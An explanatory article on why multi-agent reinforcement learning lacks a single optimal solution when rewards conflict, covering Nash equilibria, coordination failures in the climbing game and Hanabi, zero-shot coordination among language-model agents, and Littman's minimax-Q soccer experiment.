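# Why multi-agent reinforcement learning has no single optimal solution when agents' rewards conflict

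## What a single learner can optimise, and what a second reward function changes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent observes the state of its environment and acts, then receives a number (the reward) as the environment moves to a new state, and the cycle repeats. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment, such as robots in a warehouse, cars at a junction or players of a board game. Each agent has its own actions and may have its own reward, which also depends on what the other agents do.

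A single learner has a precise target, the optimal policy. When several learners have conflicting rewards, "optimal" has several competing definitions. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) poses the question "When are the policies of agents in a multi-agent system optimal?" and devotes a chapter to these definitions.

### One agent

The standard model of a single agent's problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action.

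A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state or, more generally, after each history. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, and a deterministic one always chooses the same action in the same situation. If a policy produces rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, its discounted return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … The discount γ keeps this sum finite, and 1 − γ can also be read as the chance that the process stops after any given step. The value of a policy π in state s, written V^π(s), is its average discounted return starting from s.

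*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses the example of a slippery corridor of three cells. A step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1, after which nothing more happens, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. For an agent in the middle cell that always steps right, the value v satisfies v = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × v, which gives about 0.976. From the left-hand cell, the same policy has a value of about 0.857. No other policy does better from either cell.

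Every finite discounted Markov decision process has a stationary deterministic policy π* such that V^π*(s) ≥ V^π(s) for every state s and every policy π, including policies that depend on the entire past. This requires proof because a policy has a separate value for each state, so one policy might do better than another from some states and worse from others, and the definitions alone don't guarantee that any policy is best from every state. In *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, Blackwell (1962) credits Howard with solving the discounted problem.

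A single learner can combine two policies into one that earns at least as much as the better of them from every state. If one deterministic policy does better from some states and another does better from the rest, the combined policy copies, in each state, whichever has the higher value there. It loses nothing by switching between them, because each step is one the locally better policy would have taken, and every state it reaches is worth at least as much as under the policy it copied. A finite process has only finitely many stationary deterministic policies, so repeatedly combining them produces one that no other beats from any state. Randomising cannot improve on it, because an average over several actions never exceeds the best of them.

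Memory does not help either. RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of lecture notes, proves this by measuring how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. For any policy with memory and any starting state, there is a memoryless policy with the same discounted frequencies. The expected return depends only on those frequencies, so the two policies have the same expected return.

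The usual proof runs through an operation on lists of values. Given a guess V at what each state is worth, replace the entry for s by the largest value, over all actions a, of

R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over next states. Applying the operation to any two guesses brings them closer together by a factor of at least γ. Repetition therefore drives every guess towards a single list V*, and a policy that always takes a maximising action earns exactly V*. There may be ties, and hence many optimal policies, but they all have the same values. It does not matter which of them the learner finds.

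### Several agents in one environment

Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, pointed out that this theory assumes an environment with no other adaptive agents. His alternative, the Markov game (also called a stochastic game), keeps the states and the discount but gives each agent i its own set of actions and its own reward function Rᵢ. The next state and every agent's reward depend on the joint action, which is the combination of all the agents' actions. A joint policy π consists of one policy for every agent, and Uᵢ(π) is agent i's expected discounted return when everyone follows π from the game's usual starting point. A Markov game with one agent is a Markov decision process, and one with a single state and a single step is the payoff table of elementary game theory.

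How the agents' reward functions relate matters more than anything else in the specification. In a shared-reward game, all agents have the same reward function. For example, every robot in a warehouse scores a point whenever any of them completes an order. In a zero-sum game, the rewards always add up to zero, so with two agents, as in chess, one's gain is the other's loss. All other games are mixed-motive games, in which interests partly agree and partly conflict. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of traffic, where all drivers want to avoid a crash but each also wants to arrive soon. Garrido-Merchán notes that "optimal" is unambiguous only in the shared-reward game.

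An example with two robots at a doorway shows what goes wrong in the mixed case. Robots A and B arrive from opposite sides, and only one can pass at a time. Each chooses once whether to go or wait. The first number in each cell is A's reward and the second is B's.

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | −10, −10 | 3, 1 |
| A waits | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

A collision is bad for both robots. If one goes first, it earns 3, and the other follows a little later and earns 1. If both wait, neither moves.

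Each joint policy now yields a list of values, one per agent. These lists are only partially ordered, meaning that some pairs of lists cannot be ranked. The lists (3, 1) and (1, 3) are each better than (0, 0) for both robots, but neither ranks above the other, because A does better under the first and B under the second. A joint policy is Pareto optimal if no other joint policy makes one agent better off without making another worse off.

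The single agent's values were also only partly ordered, with one number per state, but splicing resolved the difficulty. It worked because the good parts of two policies lay in different states, and a policy can act differently in different states. At the doorway, the good parts are A's 3 and B's 3, which require different joint actions at the same moment, so no third joint policy can combine them.

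The same obstacle arises when an algorithm takes the maximum over a list of action values. With one agent, each state has a row of numbers, one for each action, and the maximum is well defined. With several agents, each state has a table like the one above, with one entry per agent in each cell, so some other rule has to replace the maximum. Garrido-Merchán attributes most of the difficulties of multi-agent reinforcement learning to this substitution.

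### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that a multi-agent problem has no optimal solution may mean (1) that no policy of one agent is best against everything the others might do, (2) that no joint policy maximises every agent's return, or (3) that reasonable criteria for a solution select different joint policies, or several at once. These claims are logically separate, and each has exceptions.

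An agent's best response is a policy that earns it the most, given fixed policies for the other agents. If those policies are also stationary, the other agents are part of the environment and the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so by the theorem above it has a best response that is stationary and deterministic. But the best response can change when the other agents' policies change. If B goes, A should wait and earn 1 instead of −10. If B waits, A should go and earn 3 instead of 0. No randomised policy is best in both cases either. If A goes with probability p, its expected reward is 1 − 11p when B goes, which is highest only at p = 0, and 3p when B waits, which is highest only at p = 1.

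Littman made the point for Markov games in general, writing that for many of them "there is no policy that is undominated" because performance depends so heavily on the opponent. His explanation makes clear enough that he meant no policy is best against every opponent. The wording is loose, because in game theory a policy is dominated only if some other policy never does worse and sometimes does better. By that definition, neither going nor waiting is dominated at the doorway.

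The exception is a game where an agent has a dominant policy, which is a best response to whatever the others do. Agents whose actions do not affect one another's rewards or states have one trivially. So do the agents in the prisoner's dilemma, a game of sharp conflict covered again in the section on shared apples. Agents can also lack a dominant policy without any conflict between them, so its absence shows that they are interdependent but is only weak evidence of conflict. Albrecht and colleagues give a game in which two agents each choose A or B, and both receive 10 if they match and 0 if they do not. Their rewards are identical, but each agent's best choice depends entirely on what the other chooses.

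When rewards conflict, agents may have no common favourite, meaning a joint policy that gives every agent its highest possible return at the same time. Let Mᵢ be that highest return for agent i, taken over all joint policies. Mᵢ exists in every finite discounted game, because an agent that could choose everyone's actions would be solving a Markov decision process whose actions are the joint actions. At the doorway, both maxima are 3, but the two rewards never add up to more than 4, so no joint policy, even a randomised one, gives both agents 3.

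When agents' interests align, one joint policy can be best for all of them. This is always the case in a shared-reward game, since a joint policy that maximises one agent's return maximises everyone's. It can also happen when rewards differ. In the stag hunt, as Garrido-Merchán describes it, two hunters each choose stag or hare. They get 4 each if both choose stag and 3 each if both choose hare. If they choose differently, the one who chose stag gets 1 and the other gets 3. Their reward functions differ, but hunting the stag together is best for both. In a two-agent zero-sum game, by contrast, no joint policy is best for both agents unless every joint policy gives the same returns, because maximising A's return minimises B's.

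Two agents can each have a dominant policy without sharing a favourite joint policy, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The reverse is also possible. In the stag hunt, both agents favour the same joint policy, but neither has a dominant policy.

### Choosing a criterion

When a common favourite is missing, something else has to say which joint policies count as solutions. A criterion of this kind is a solution concept. The most used is the Nash equilibrium, a joint policy in which every agent's policy is a best response to the others'. In symbols, for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′,

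Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(π),

where π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of all agents except i. The idea goes back to Nash, in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950), who started from the observation that each combination of strategies fixes a payment to every player. With one agent there are no others to respond to, and the definition reduces to the ordinary optimal policy.

Another criterion is welfare, the sum of the agents' expected returns. A joint policy with the highest welfare is always Pareto optimal, because raising one agent's expected return without lowering another's would increase the sum. However, a Pareto optimal joint policy can still have low welfare, for example when one agent receives nearly all of a small total.

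The doorway problem has three Nash equilibria: A goes and B waits, B goes and A waits, or both robots randomise. If A goes with probability p and B with probability q, A's expected reward is 3p + q − 14pq. A is indifferent between going and waiting exactly when q = 3/14, and the same holds for B with the roles exchanged, so in the randomised equilibrium each robot goes with probability 3/14. The robots then collide about one time in twenty and both wait about 62% of the time. Each robot's expected reward is about 0.21, which is less than it would get in either of the other equilibria. Those two are both Pareto optimal and both maximise welfare, with a total reward of 4, while the randomised equilibrium does neither. A robot that judged policies only by their worst case, as in the minimax approach of the soccer section, would instead go with probability 1/14.

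So the criteria give different answers, and even where they agree, they leave two solutions that the robots rank in opposite order. Unlike tied optimal policies for a single agent, these solutions are not interchangeable, because choosing between them moves reward from one robot to the other. It is also unsafe for each robot to follow the solution it prefers, because both would then go.

A designer could break the tie by maximising a weighted sum, w_A·U_A + w_B·U_B. Sending A first scores 3w_A + w_B and sending B first scores w_A + 3w_B, so A goes first exactly when w_A is larger. With fixed weights, the problem becomes a Markov decision process over joint actions, and the whole single-agent theory applies. The resulting optimum is valid but depends on the weights. Equal weights do not remove this dependence, because the scale of a reward function also acts as a weight. Doubling B's rewards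 changes the two orderly outcomes to (3, 2) and (1, 6), with totals of 5 and 7, so maximising welfare now puts B first. The Nash equilibria and the Pareto optimal joint policies do not change.

In the doorway example, the orderly equilibria also have the highest welfare, but in the game of Chicken no equilibrium does. Two drivers head for each other, and each can stay on course or leave it. Albrecht and colleagues give both drivers 6 if both leave and 0 if both stay; if only one stays, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. Welfare is highest, at 12, when both leave, but this is not an equilibrium because either driver could gain 1 by staying on course instead. In the Nash equilibria, the drivers receive (7, 2), (2, 7) or, if they randomise, an average of about 4.7 each.

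This third claim also has limits. If one joint policy gives every agent its maximum return, it meets every criterion. It is a Nash equilibrium because no agent can exceed its own maximum, and it has the highest welfare under any positive weights. Other equilibria may exist, as when both players in a stag hunt choose hare, but no agent prefers them. In two-agent zero-sum games, every Nash equilibrium gives each agent the same return, so having several is harmless. Pareto optimality and total welfare don't help to choose between joint policies in these games, because every joint policy is Pareto optimal and the returns always sum to zero.

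### Equilibria always exist

A game with conflicting rewards still has solutions. In *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, Fink (1964) proved that every finite discounted Markov game has a Nash equilibrium in stationary policies, for any number of agents and any reward functions. His motivating example was firms competing for a market over successive periods, where conditions in each period depend partly on what the firms did in the previous one.

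The proof reuses the single-agent theory. Given a joint policy x, each agent faces a Markov decision process when the others follow their parts of x, so the operation on value lists converges to the best value that agent can reach from each state. (Fink minimises costs instead of maximising rewards, but the argument is the same.) The best responses to x are the joint policies in which each agent's part attains those best values against the others' parts of x. They form a convex set, because an agent's expected return in a state is linear in its own action probabilities, so any mixture of two best choices is also a best choice. The set also varies with x in a suitably continuous way. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some x is a best response to itself, which makes it an equilibrium from every starting state. No agent could gain by deviating to a policy with memory, because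 the others' policies are stationary, so it would still face a Markov decision process, where memory doesn't help.

Takahashi (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, used a closely related proof to extend the result to games in which agents choose from a continuous range of actions. He required the range to be compact and the rewards and transition probabilities to vary continuously with the actions. Instead of discounting rewards, he assumed that play stops at each step with at least some fixed positive probability.

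Both theorems allow equilibrium policies to randomise, which some games require. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can beat any deterministic policy every time, and the only equilibrium has both players choosing uniformly at random. A second reward function therefore removes the guarantee of a deterministic solution. It also removes the guarantee that the values are unique. Fink's argument proves that at least one fixed point exists, but it gives no way to choose among the three in the doorway example.

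## Hanabi and other games with one shared reward

Both guarantees hold again when all the agents have the same reward function. If a central controller sees the full state and chooses every agent's action, the game is an ordinary Markov decision process over joint actions, which has a deterministic optimal policy and a single optimal value for each state.

A central controller's problem can be very large, because ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions, but the goal is still to maximize one shared reward. Coordination becomes a problem when the agents choose separately. Garrido-Merchán accepts the reduction to one decision process for a central controller and rejects it for independent learners, because the reduction preserves the optimal value but discards the information about which of several optimal joint actions each agent will pick.

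*Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games* (Wang and Sandholm, 2002) gives an example of how much coordination can matter when agents share a reward. Three agents each choose one of three actions. They all receive 10 if they make the same choice, 5 if they make three different choices, and −20 otherwise. A single controller choosing for all three agents can get 10 by picking any one of the three actions for everyone. Each action is therefore part of an optimal combination, but if the agents choose among them independently and uniformly at random, they all match only one time in nine, and the average reward is about −11.

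A designer can prevent this miscoordination by ranking the joint actions in advance and telling every agent to play its part of the first optimal one on the list. Bab and Brafman (2008), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Common Interest and Fixed Sum Stochastic Games*, gave some of their learners a shared ranking like this. But Wang and Sandholm point out that a designer may be unable to impose a convention, and that agents with separate, noisy samples of the reward may never notice that two joint actions are tied. Their algorithm was the first proven to converge, with probability 1, to an optimal equilibrium in any shared-reward Markov game. It treats all joint actions with estimated values close enough to the best as equally good, and each agent responds to a sample of its teammates' recent actions until they settle on one of the good joint actions. It works only if the agents learn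 together and observe one another's actions.

### The climbing game

Learners can also miss the optimum when there is only one. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) studied independent learners, which keep a running estimate of the reward for each of their own actions and ignore the other agents' actions. One test case was the climbing game, in which agent A chooses a column, agent B chooses a row, and both receive the number in that cell.

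| | a0 | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b0 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| b1 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| b2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Both agents want (a0, b0). Early in training, however, each explores almost at random, so the other's estimates are close to the average of a row or column. For A, these averages are

- a0: (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 ≈ −6.3
- a1: (−30 + 7 + 0) / 3 ≈ −7.7
- a2: (0 + 6 + 5) / 3 ≈ 3.7

For B, they are about −6.3 for b0, −5.7 for b1 and 1.7 for b2. Their actions in the optimal pair look very bad to both agents, so they settle on the safe pair (a2, b2), which gives a reward of 5.

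The agents don't stay at the safe pair permanently, because it is not an equilibrium. While A plays a2, B can raise the shared reward to 6 by switching to b1, and A can then raise it to 7 by switching to a1. They stop at (a1, b1) because neither agent can gain by switching alone, and an agent that switches alone to its part of the optimum lowers the reward to −30. If A mixes only a0 and a1, b0 becomes B's best action only once A plays a0 more than 73% of the time.

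Claus and Boutilier also tested joint-action learners, which estimate a value for every cell of the table and count the partner's past actions. Surprisingly, this extra information helped little, and they performed much like the independent learners. Joint-action learners can learn that the top-left cell is worth 11, but they still rate each action by its average value against the partner's past actions.

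Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022) report in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that many later algorithms based on neural networks also fail in the climbing game. Their remedy assumes that the partner will make the best possible reply, so it rates each action by the maximum of its column instead of the average. A's three actions are then worth 11, 7 and 6, and A chooses a0. This assumption is safe only because both agents favour the same outcome. It also doesn't break ties between actions with the same maximum.

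When several solutions are equally good, agents that train together settle on one by chance. Claus and Boutilier's independent learners played a game that gave a reward of 10 for matching actions and 0 otherwise. They coordinated quickly, and each of the two solutions emerged in about half of the trials. Agents from the same trial get the full reward together, but if agents from different trials were paired, about half of the new pairs would get nothing.

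### Private conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5. The team builds one stack per colour in rising order and scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight hint tokens to point out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand. Discarding recovers a token. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card out of order, and the game ends when no lives are left.

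In Hanabi, no player sees the full state, so a controller that sees it is not a fair model of the team. The usual model is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, in which each agent acts on its own history of observations. An optimal joint policy still exists, but deciding whether any joint policy reaches a given return over a finite horizon is NEXP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every instance.

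In practice, researchers usually train Hanabi agents by self-play, where one training run controls every seat. Hints are scarce, so a team does better if a hint conveys more than its literal content. "Blue" might also mean "play your newest card". But the five colours are interchangeable, so a convention that uses red for this purpose works equally well, and each run picks one arbitrarily. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found an agent that hinted one colour to mean "discard your first card", while a partner from a different run understood the same hint as "play your second card". (Self-play also breeds conventions among rivals, as in the seven-player game Diplomacy.)

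The test that exposes such conventions is cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Let J(π₁, ρ₂) be the expected return when the first seat follows its part of joint policy π and the second seat follows its part of joint policy ρ. The cross-play score of the two runs is

½ [J(π₁, ρ₂) + J(ρ₁, π₂)],

and the self-play score of π is J(π₁, π₂). If the self-play scores are high and the cross-play score is low, each run has found a good joint policy and the parts don't fit together.

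### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues introduce their remedy with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and receive a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play always ends on a lever with a reward of 1. But nothing distinguishes those nine levers, so two agents from separate runs match only one time in nine, for an average reward of about 0.11. They would do much better to pull the 0.9 lever, the only one that both can identify.

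Other-Play is a training method that builds this reasoning into the objective. It takes as given a set Φ of symmetries, which are relabellings of states, actions and observations that leave the game unchanged, and it looks for the joint policy that maximises

the average, over all φ in Φ, of J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after relabelling. In Hanabi, the symmetries are the permutations of the five colours. During training, each agent sees every game through its own random permutation, so the card that one agent sees as blue may look red to the other. A convention that depends on a particular colour then fails as often as it would with a stranger, and training abandons it. Conventions based on rank survive.

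Hu and colleagues trained 12 models with each of four methods, varying the network and the random seed, and paired all the models within each method. The base algorithm was the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), at the time the strongest reinforcement learner for Hanabi. Some versions had the auxiliary task of predicting whether each card in the agent's own hand was playable or safe to discard.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
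|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so the collapse to 2.52 could not be predicted from them. Other-Play barely lowers the self-play score and recovers most of the loss. Handling symmetries does not explain all of the improvement, however, because the auxiliary task uses no symmetries and alone did slightly better than Other-Play alone. Hu and colleagues suggest that the auxiliary task encourages agents to act on what the hints literally reveal. Other-Play also still allows conventions that treat all colours alike. One of its agents used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which no permutation of colours can disrupt.

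A small trial with people gave similar results. Twenty members of a board-game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent.

### Unfamiliar partners since 2025

Other-Play requires the symmetries to be specified in advance. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) reports better results in Hanabi without them, achieved by raising one setting of a standard algorithm, the entropy bonus. Many learning algorithms include a small bonus of this kind in the objective to reward an agent for keeping its action probabilities spread out. Committing to one of two equivalent conventions requires lopsided probabilities, so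 a larger bonus discourages it. After training, the agent takes its most probable action. Raising the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the cross-play score of two-player teams from 15.45 to 24.45, while their self-play score barely changed, from 24.51 to 24.48.

In two-player Hanabi, the gap between runs of the same algorithm has nearly closed. The method did not work in Yokai, a newer cooperative benchmark, where the gap closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

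Agents trained in separate runs of the same program are still fairly similar, which could inflate their scores when they play together. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this by varying the code, including the network, the learning-rate schedule and the initial weights. They kept 11 implementations of Other-Play that performed adequately in Yokai. Agents from the same implementation averaged 4.89 together, and agents from different ones averaged 4.85. The differences in code did not visibly hurt scores in this one game, but the setting assumes that every designer has agreed to use Other-Play.

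Language-model agents from different companies have no such agreement. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested them on a game much simpler than Hanabi. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which. A correct guess adds 10 to their shared reward and a wrong one subtracts 10. Alice can signal with a light, which doesn't change the reward, or remove the wall, which subtracts 5. Either player can also end the game for a small reward. If both players know what the light means, they can get the full 10. Strangers have no way to know, so the sensible choice is to remove the wall and take a certain 5.

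The agents were prompted to aim for high cross-play scores, but many still chose the light. In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, recognised that "on" could equally well mean cat or dog, but signalled anyway because it thought "on" naturally means cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided it naturally means dog. More reasoning did not reliably help. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall 74% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol only 11%.

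When all the agents received a short instruction to avoid any convention that could be swapped for an equivalent one, they consistently removed the wall. The instruction can also make agents too cautious. In a ten-round version, where partners have time to establish a code as they play, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged about 96 points with a copy of itself without the instruction. With the instruction, it took the safe option every round and scored 50.

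*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports preliminary results in full Hanabi for mixed teams of one Grok 3 Mini and one to four copies of o4-mini. These teams scored between the two models' self-play averages of 14.9 and 11.3, and their scores did not collapse as the SAD agents' did. But both averages are far below the 24 points that specialised agents reach, so these teams had less sophisticated coordination to lose.

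In all these games, the agents fail to find an optimum or to agree on one, but they don't disagree about which outcomes are optimal. Both players of the climbing game would rather have 11 than 7. In the lever game, strangers should choose differently from partners who trained together, but both designers still want to maximise the same expected score, so they have good reason to adopt a common training method. A convention that picks one of several tied optima does not lower any agent's reward, whereas any rule about who goes first at the doorway favours one robot over the other.

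## A soccer game with opposed rewards

Two agents with exactly opposite rewards have no outcome they can agree on. Game theory still assigns a single value to every state of their game, which it does not do for the robots at the doorway. In 1994, Littman used this result to build a learning algorithm, which he tested on a small soccer game.

### Rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and a tie gives both players 0. Paper is the best action against rock and the worst against scissors. Rock and scissors also each beat one action and lose to another, so no policy is best against every opponent. Game theorists instead judge each policy against the opponent that is worst for it, and they call a policy that does best by this standard a minimax policy.

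Suppose a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, and wants to guarantee an expected reward of at least V. Against rock, paper wins and scissors loses, so the expected reward is p − s. The full set of requirements is

- p − s ≥ V (against rock)
- s − r ≥ V (against paper)
- r − p ≥ V (against scissors)

together with r + p + s = 1. Adding the three inequalities gives 0 ≥ 3V, so no policy can guarantee more than 0. With V = 0 they become p ≥ s ≥ r ≥ p, which forces each probability to be 1/3. Opponents who randomise need no separate check, because the result against them is an average of these three cases. Maximising V under linear constraints like these is a linear program, a type of problem that standard methods solve routinely.

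The opponent can also hold the player to 0 by choosing uniformly at random, so the two guarantees meet. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that this happens in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Let u(x, y) be A's expected reward when A uses policy x and B uses policy y. The minimax theorem is the equation

max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y).

On the left side of the equation, A commits to its probabilities first and B picks the most damaging reply. On the right, B commits first. The theorem means that neither player does worse by committing first, and the common number v is the value of the game. This equality depends on randomisation. If the players of rock-paper-scissors could use only deterministic policies, whoever committed first would lose, so the left side would be −1 and the right side 1.

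Each player may have several minimax policies, but any of A's forms a Nash equilibrium with any of B's, because A's policy guarantees A at least v and B's policy holds A to at most v. So unlike the robots at the doorway, the players don't have to coordinate on one equilibrium.

### Shapley's extension to many states

Shapley extended the theorem to Markov games in 1953. He showed that every finite discounted two-player zero-sum game has a value from each starting state and that both players have optimal stationary policies (Attia and Oliu-Barton, 2018, *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*).

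The proof closely resembles the one for a single agent. Given a guess V at what each state is worth to A, write a payoff table for every state s, in which the entry for A's action a and B's action o is

R(s, a, o) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a, o) V(s′).

Then replace V(s) with the minimax value of that table. If no entry of a table changes by more than some amount, its minimax value doesn't either. So each round multiplies the largest difference between two guesses by at most γ, and repetition drives all guesses to one list of values. (The argument needs opposed rewards, and a two-state game in a later section defeats the corresponding procedure for Nash equilibria.)

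In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman admits that he learned only afterwards that Shapley's convergence result was older than the theory of Markov decision processes, which dates from 1957. He had thought of Markov games as a generalisation of decision processes, but historically decision processes came later, as a restriction of Markov games.

Even when a game has a unique value, a sensible algorithm may fail to find it. Researchers have long tried to speed up Shapley's procedure by borrowing shortcuts from the single-agent case, where each new policy is at least as good as the last. With two players, an improvement for one side can undo an improvement for the other. *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (Badger, Huang and Petrik, 2026) shows that a fast algorithm published in 1991 with a proof of convergence can loop forever,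 even in small games. The paper also gives a fast method that does converge.

### Minimax-Q

Shapley's procedure requires the rewards and transition probabilities in advance. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989 for single agents, does without them. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. When it takes a in s, receives r and arrives in s′, it moves the estimate part of the way towards

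r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′).

Littman's algorithm, minimax-Q, adds the opponent's action o to the table of estimates and changes how the agent values the next state. He ran it as follows in his experiments.

1. Set every Q(s, a, o) and every V(s) to 1, give all actions equal probability in the policy π, and set the learning rate α to 1.
2. In state s, pick an action at random with probability 0.2, to keep exploring. Otherwise draw an action from π(s, ·).
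3. After observing the opponent's action o, the reward r and the next state s′, replace Q(s, a, o) with (1 − α) Q(s, a, o) + α [r + γ V(s′)].
4. Solve a linear program for state s, the same kind as for rock-paper-scissors. It finds the probabilities π(s, ·) for which the smallest of the sums Σ π(s, a′) Q(s, a′, o′), one for each opposing action o′, is as large as possible.
5. Set V(s) to that smallest sum.
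6. Multiply α by 0.9999954 and return to step 2. After a million steps, α has fallen to 0.01.

Ordinary Q-learning replaces steps 4 and 5 with a maximum over the agent's own actions. It does not record o, so its estimates average over the opponent's actions. Minimax-Q requires the opponent's actions as input but does not estimate how likely they are. In the limit, it should therefore learn the same values against any training opponent, as long as all combinations of actions keep occurring in every state.

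Solving a linear program at every step takes a lot of computation. In games where the players alternate, such as chess, an optimal deterministic policy exists, and a simple maximum of minimums can replace the linear program. Littman had no proof in 1994 that minimax-Q converges. He and Csaba Szepesvári later worked on general conditions for convergence, which the algorithm satisfies.

### The soccer experiment

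The field is a grid of four rows and five columns. Players A and B stand on different squares, and one of them has the ball. On each turn, both choose to move north, south, east or west or to stand still, and the game carries out the two moves in random order. If a player tries to enter the other's square, it stays where it is and the other player gets or keeps the ball, so standing where the opponent wants to go is a good defence. Carrying the ball into the correct goal scores one point. The players then return to their starting squares, and one of them, chosen at random, gets the ball. A discount factor of 0.9 makes early goals worth more than late ones.

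The game has at most 20 × 19 × 2 = 760 states, counting the players' positions and who has the ball, yet players still need to randomise. In one of Littman's examples, the defender stands in player A's way, and a clever defender can block any deterministic choice by A indefinitely. If A chooses randomly between standing still and moving south, the defender sometimes guesses wrong and leaves an opening.

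Littman trained four policies for a million steps each. MR and MM used minimax-Q, with MR trained against a player that acts at random and MM against another minimax-Q learner. QR and QQ used Q-learning, with QR trained against a random player and QQ against another Q-learner.

He then froze the policies and tested each one against three opponents for 100,000 steps per opponent. The first opponent was the random player. The second was a deterministic policy that Littman wrote by hand, with simple rules for scoring and blocking. It won 99.5% of its games against the random player. The third was a challenger trained with Q-learning, with a separate one for each frozen policy. To imitate the discount, he gave every step a 10% chance of ending the game in a draw. The table shows the share of decided games that each policy won, with the number of decided games in brackets.

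| Opponent | MR | MM | QR | QQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 99.3% (6,500) | 99.3% (7,200) | 99.4% (11,300) | 99.5% (8,600) |
| Hand-built policy | 48.1% (4,300) | 53.7% (5,300) | 26.1% (14,300) | 76.3% (3,300) |
| Own challenger | 35.0% (4,300) | 37.5% (4,400) | 0.0% (5,500) | 0.0% (1,200) |

Against the random player, the percentages are almost identical. Against the hand-built policy, QQ did best and QR worst, but Littman attributes this to luck. QQ happened to learn a defence that was perfect against that opponent, and he thought a slightly different opponent could have reversed the order.

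Neither Q-learning policy scored a goal against its challenger, while the minimax-Q policies kept scoring. Q-learning searches for deterministic policies, and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. A challenger can find that defence by training against an opponent whose policy is fixed.

MM and MR still lost more often than they won. The game treats both players alike, so a true minimax policy should at least break even against any challenger. Littman called MM beatable "but only barely so", which understates its losses in five of every eight decided games. He attributed the losses to training for only a million steps, which he considered too few for convergence. MM's small advantage over MR supports this, since the training opponent should make no difference after convergence.

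### What the guarantee costs

Against the random player, QR decided 11,300 games in the time that MR and MM decided 6,500 and 7,200. Because roughly 10,000 games in each test must have ended in draws, QR won a little over half of the games it started, and the minimax-Q policies won about 40%. QR had learned to beat a player that moves at random, while MR, though trained against the same player, had learned a policy suited to an ideal opponent.

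The minimax policy has the same drawback in rock-paper-scissors, where it doesn't exploit an opponent's mistakes at all. It averages 0 even against someone who always plays rock, though playing paper would win every round. In soccer, the minimax-Q policies did exploit the random player's mistakes, but more slowly than QR did.

So zero-sum games have a unique value because "optimal" is defined differently for them. A single agent's optimal policy earns the most reward possible, while a player's optimal policy in a zero-sum game maximizes the reward the player is guaranteed whatever the opponent does. Another policy may earn more against a particular opponent.

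Exploitability is the standard measure of how far a policy falls short of the guarantee. It is the amount by which a best-responding opponent can push the policy's return below the value of the game, or v − min_y u(x, y) for A's policy x. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing uniformly has exploitability 0 and always playing rock has exploitability 1. Playing rock half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time has exploitability 0.25, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. Littman's challengers give a lower limit on exploitability in soccer, since a better-trained challenger might win by more.

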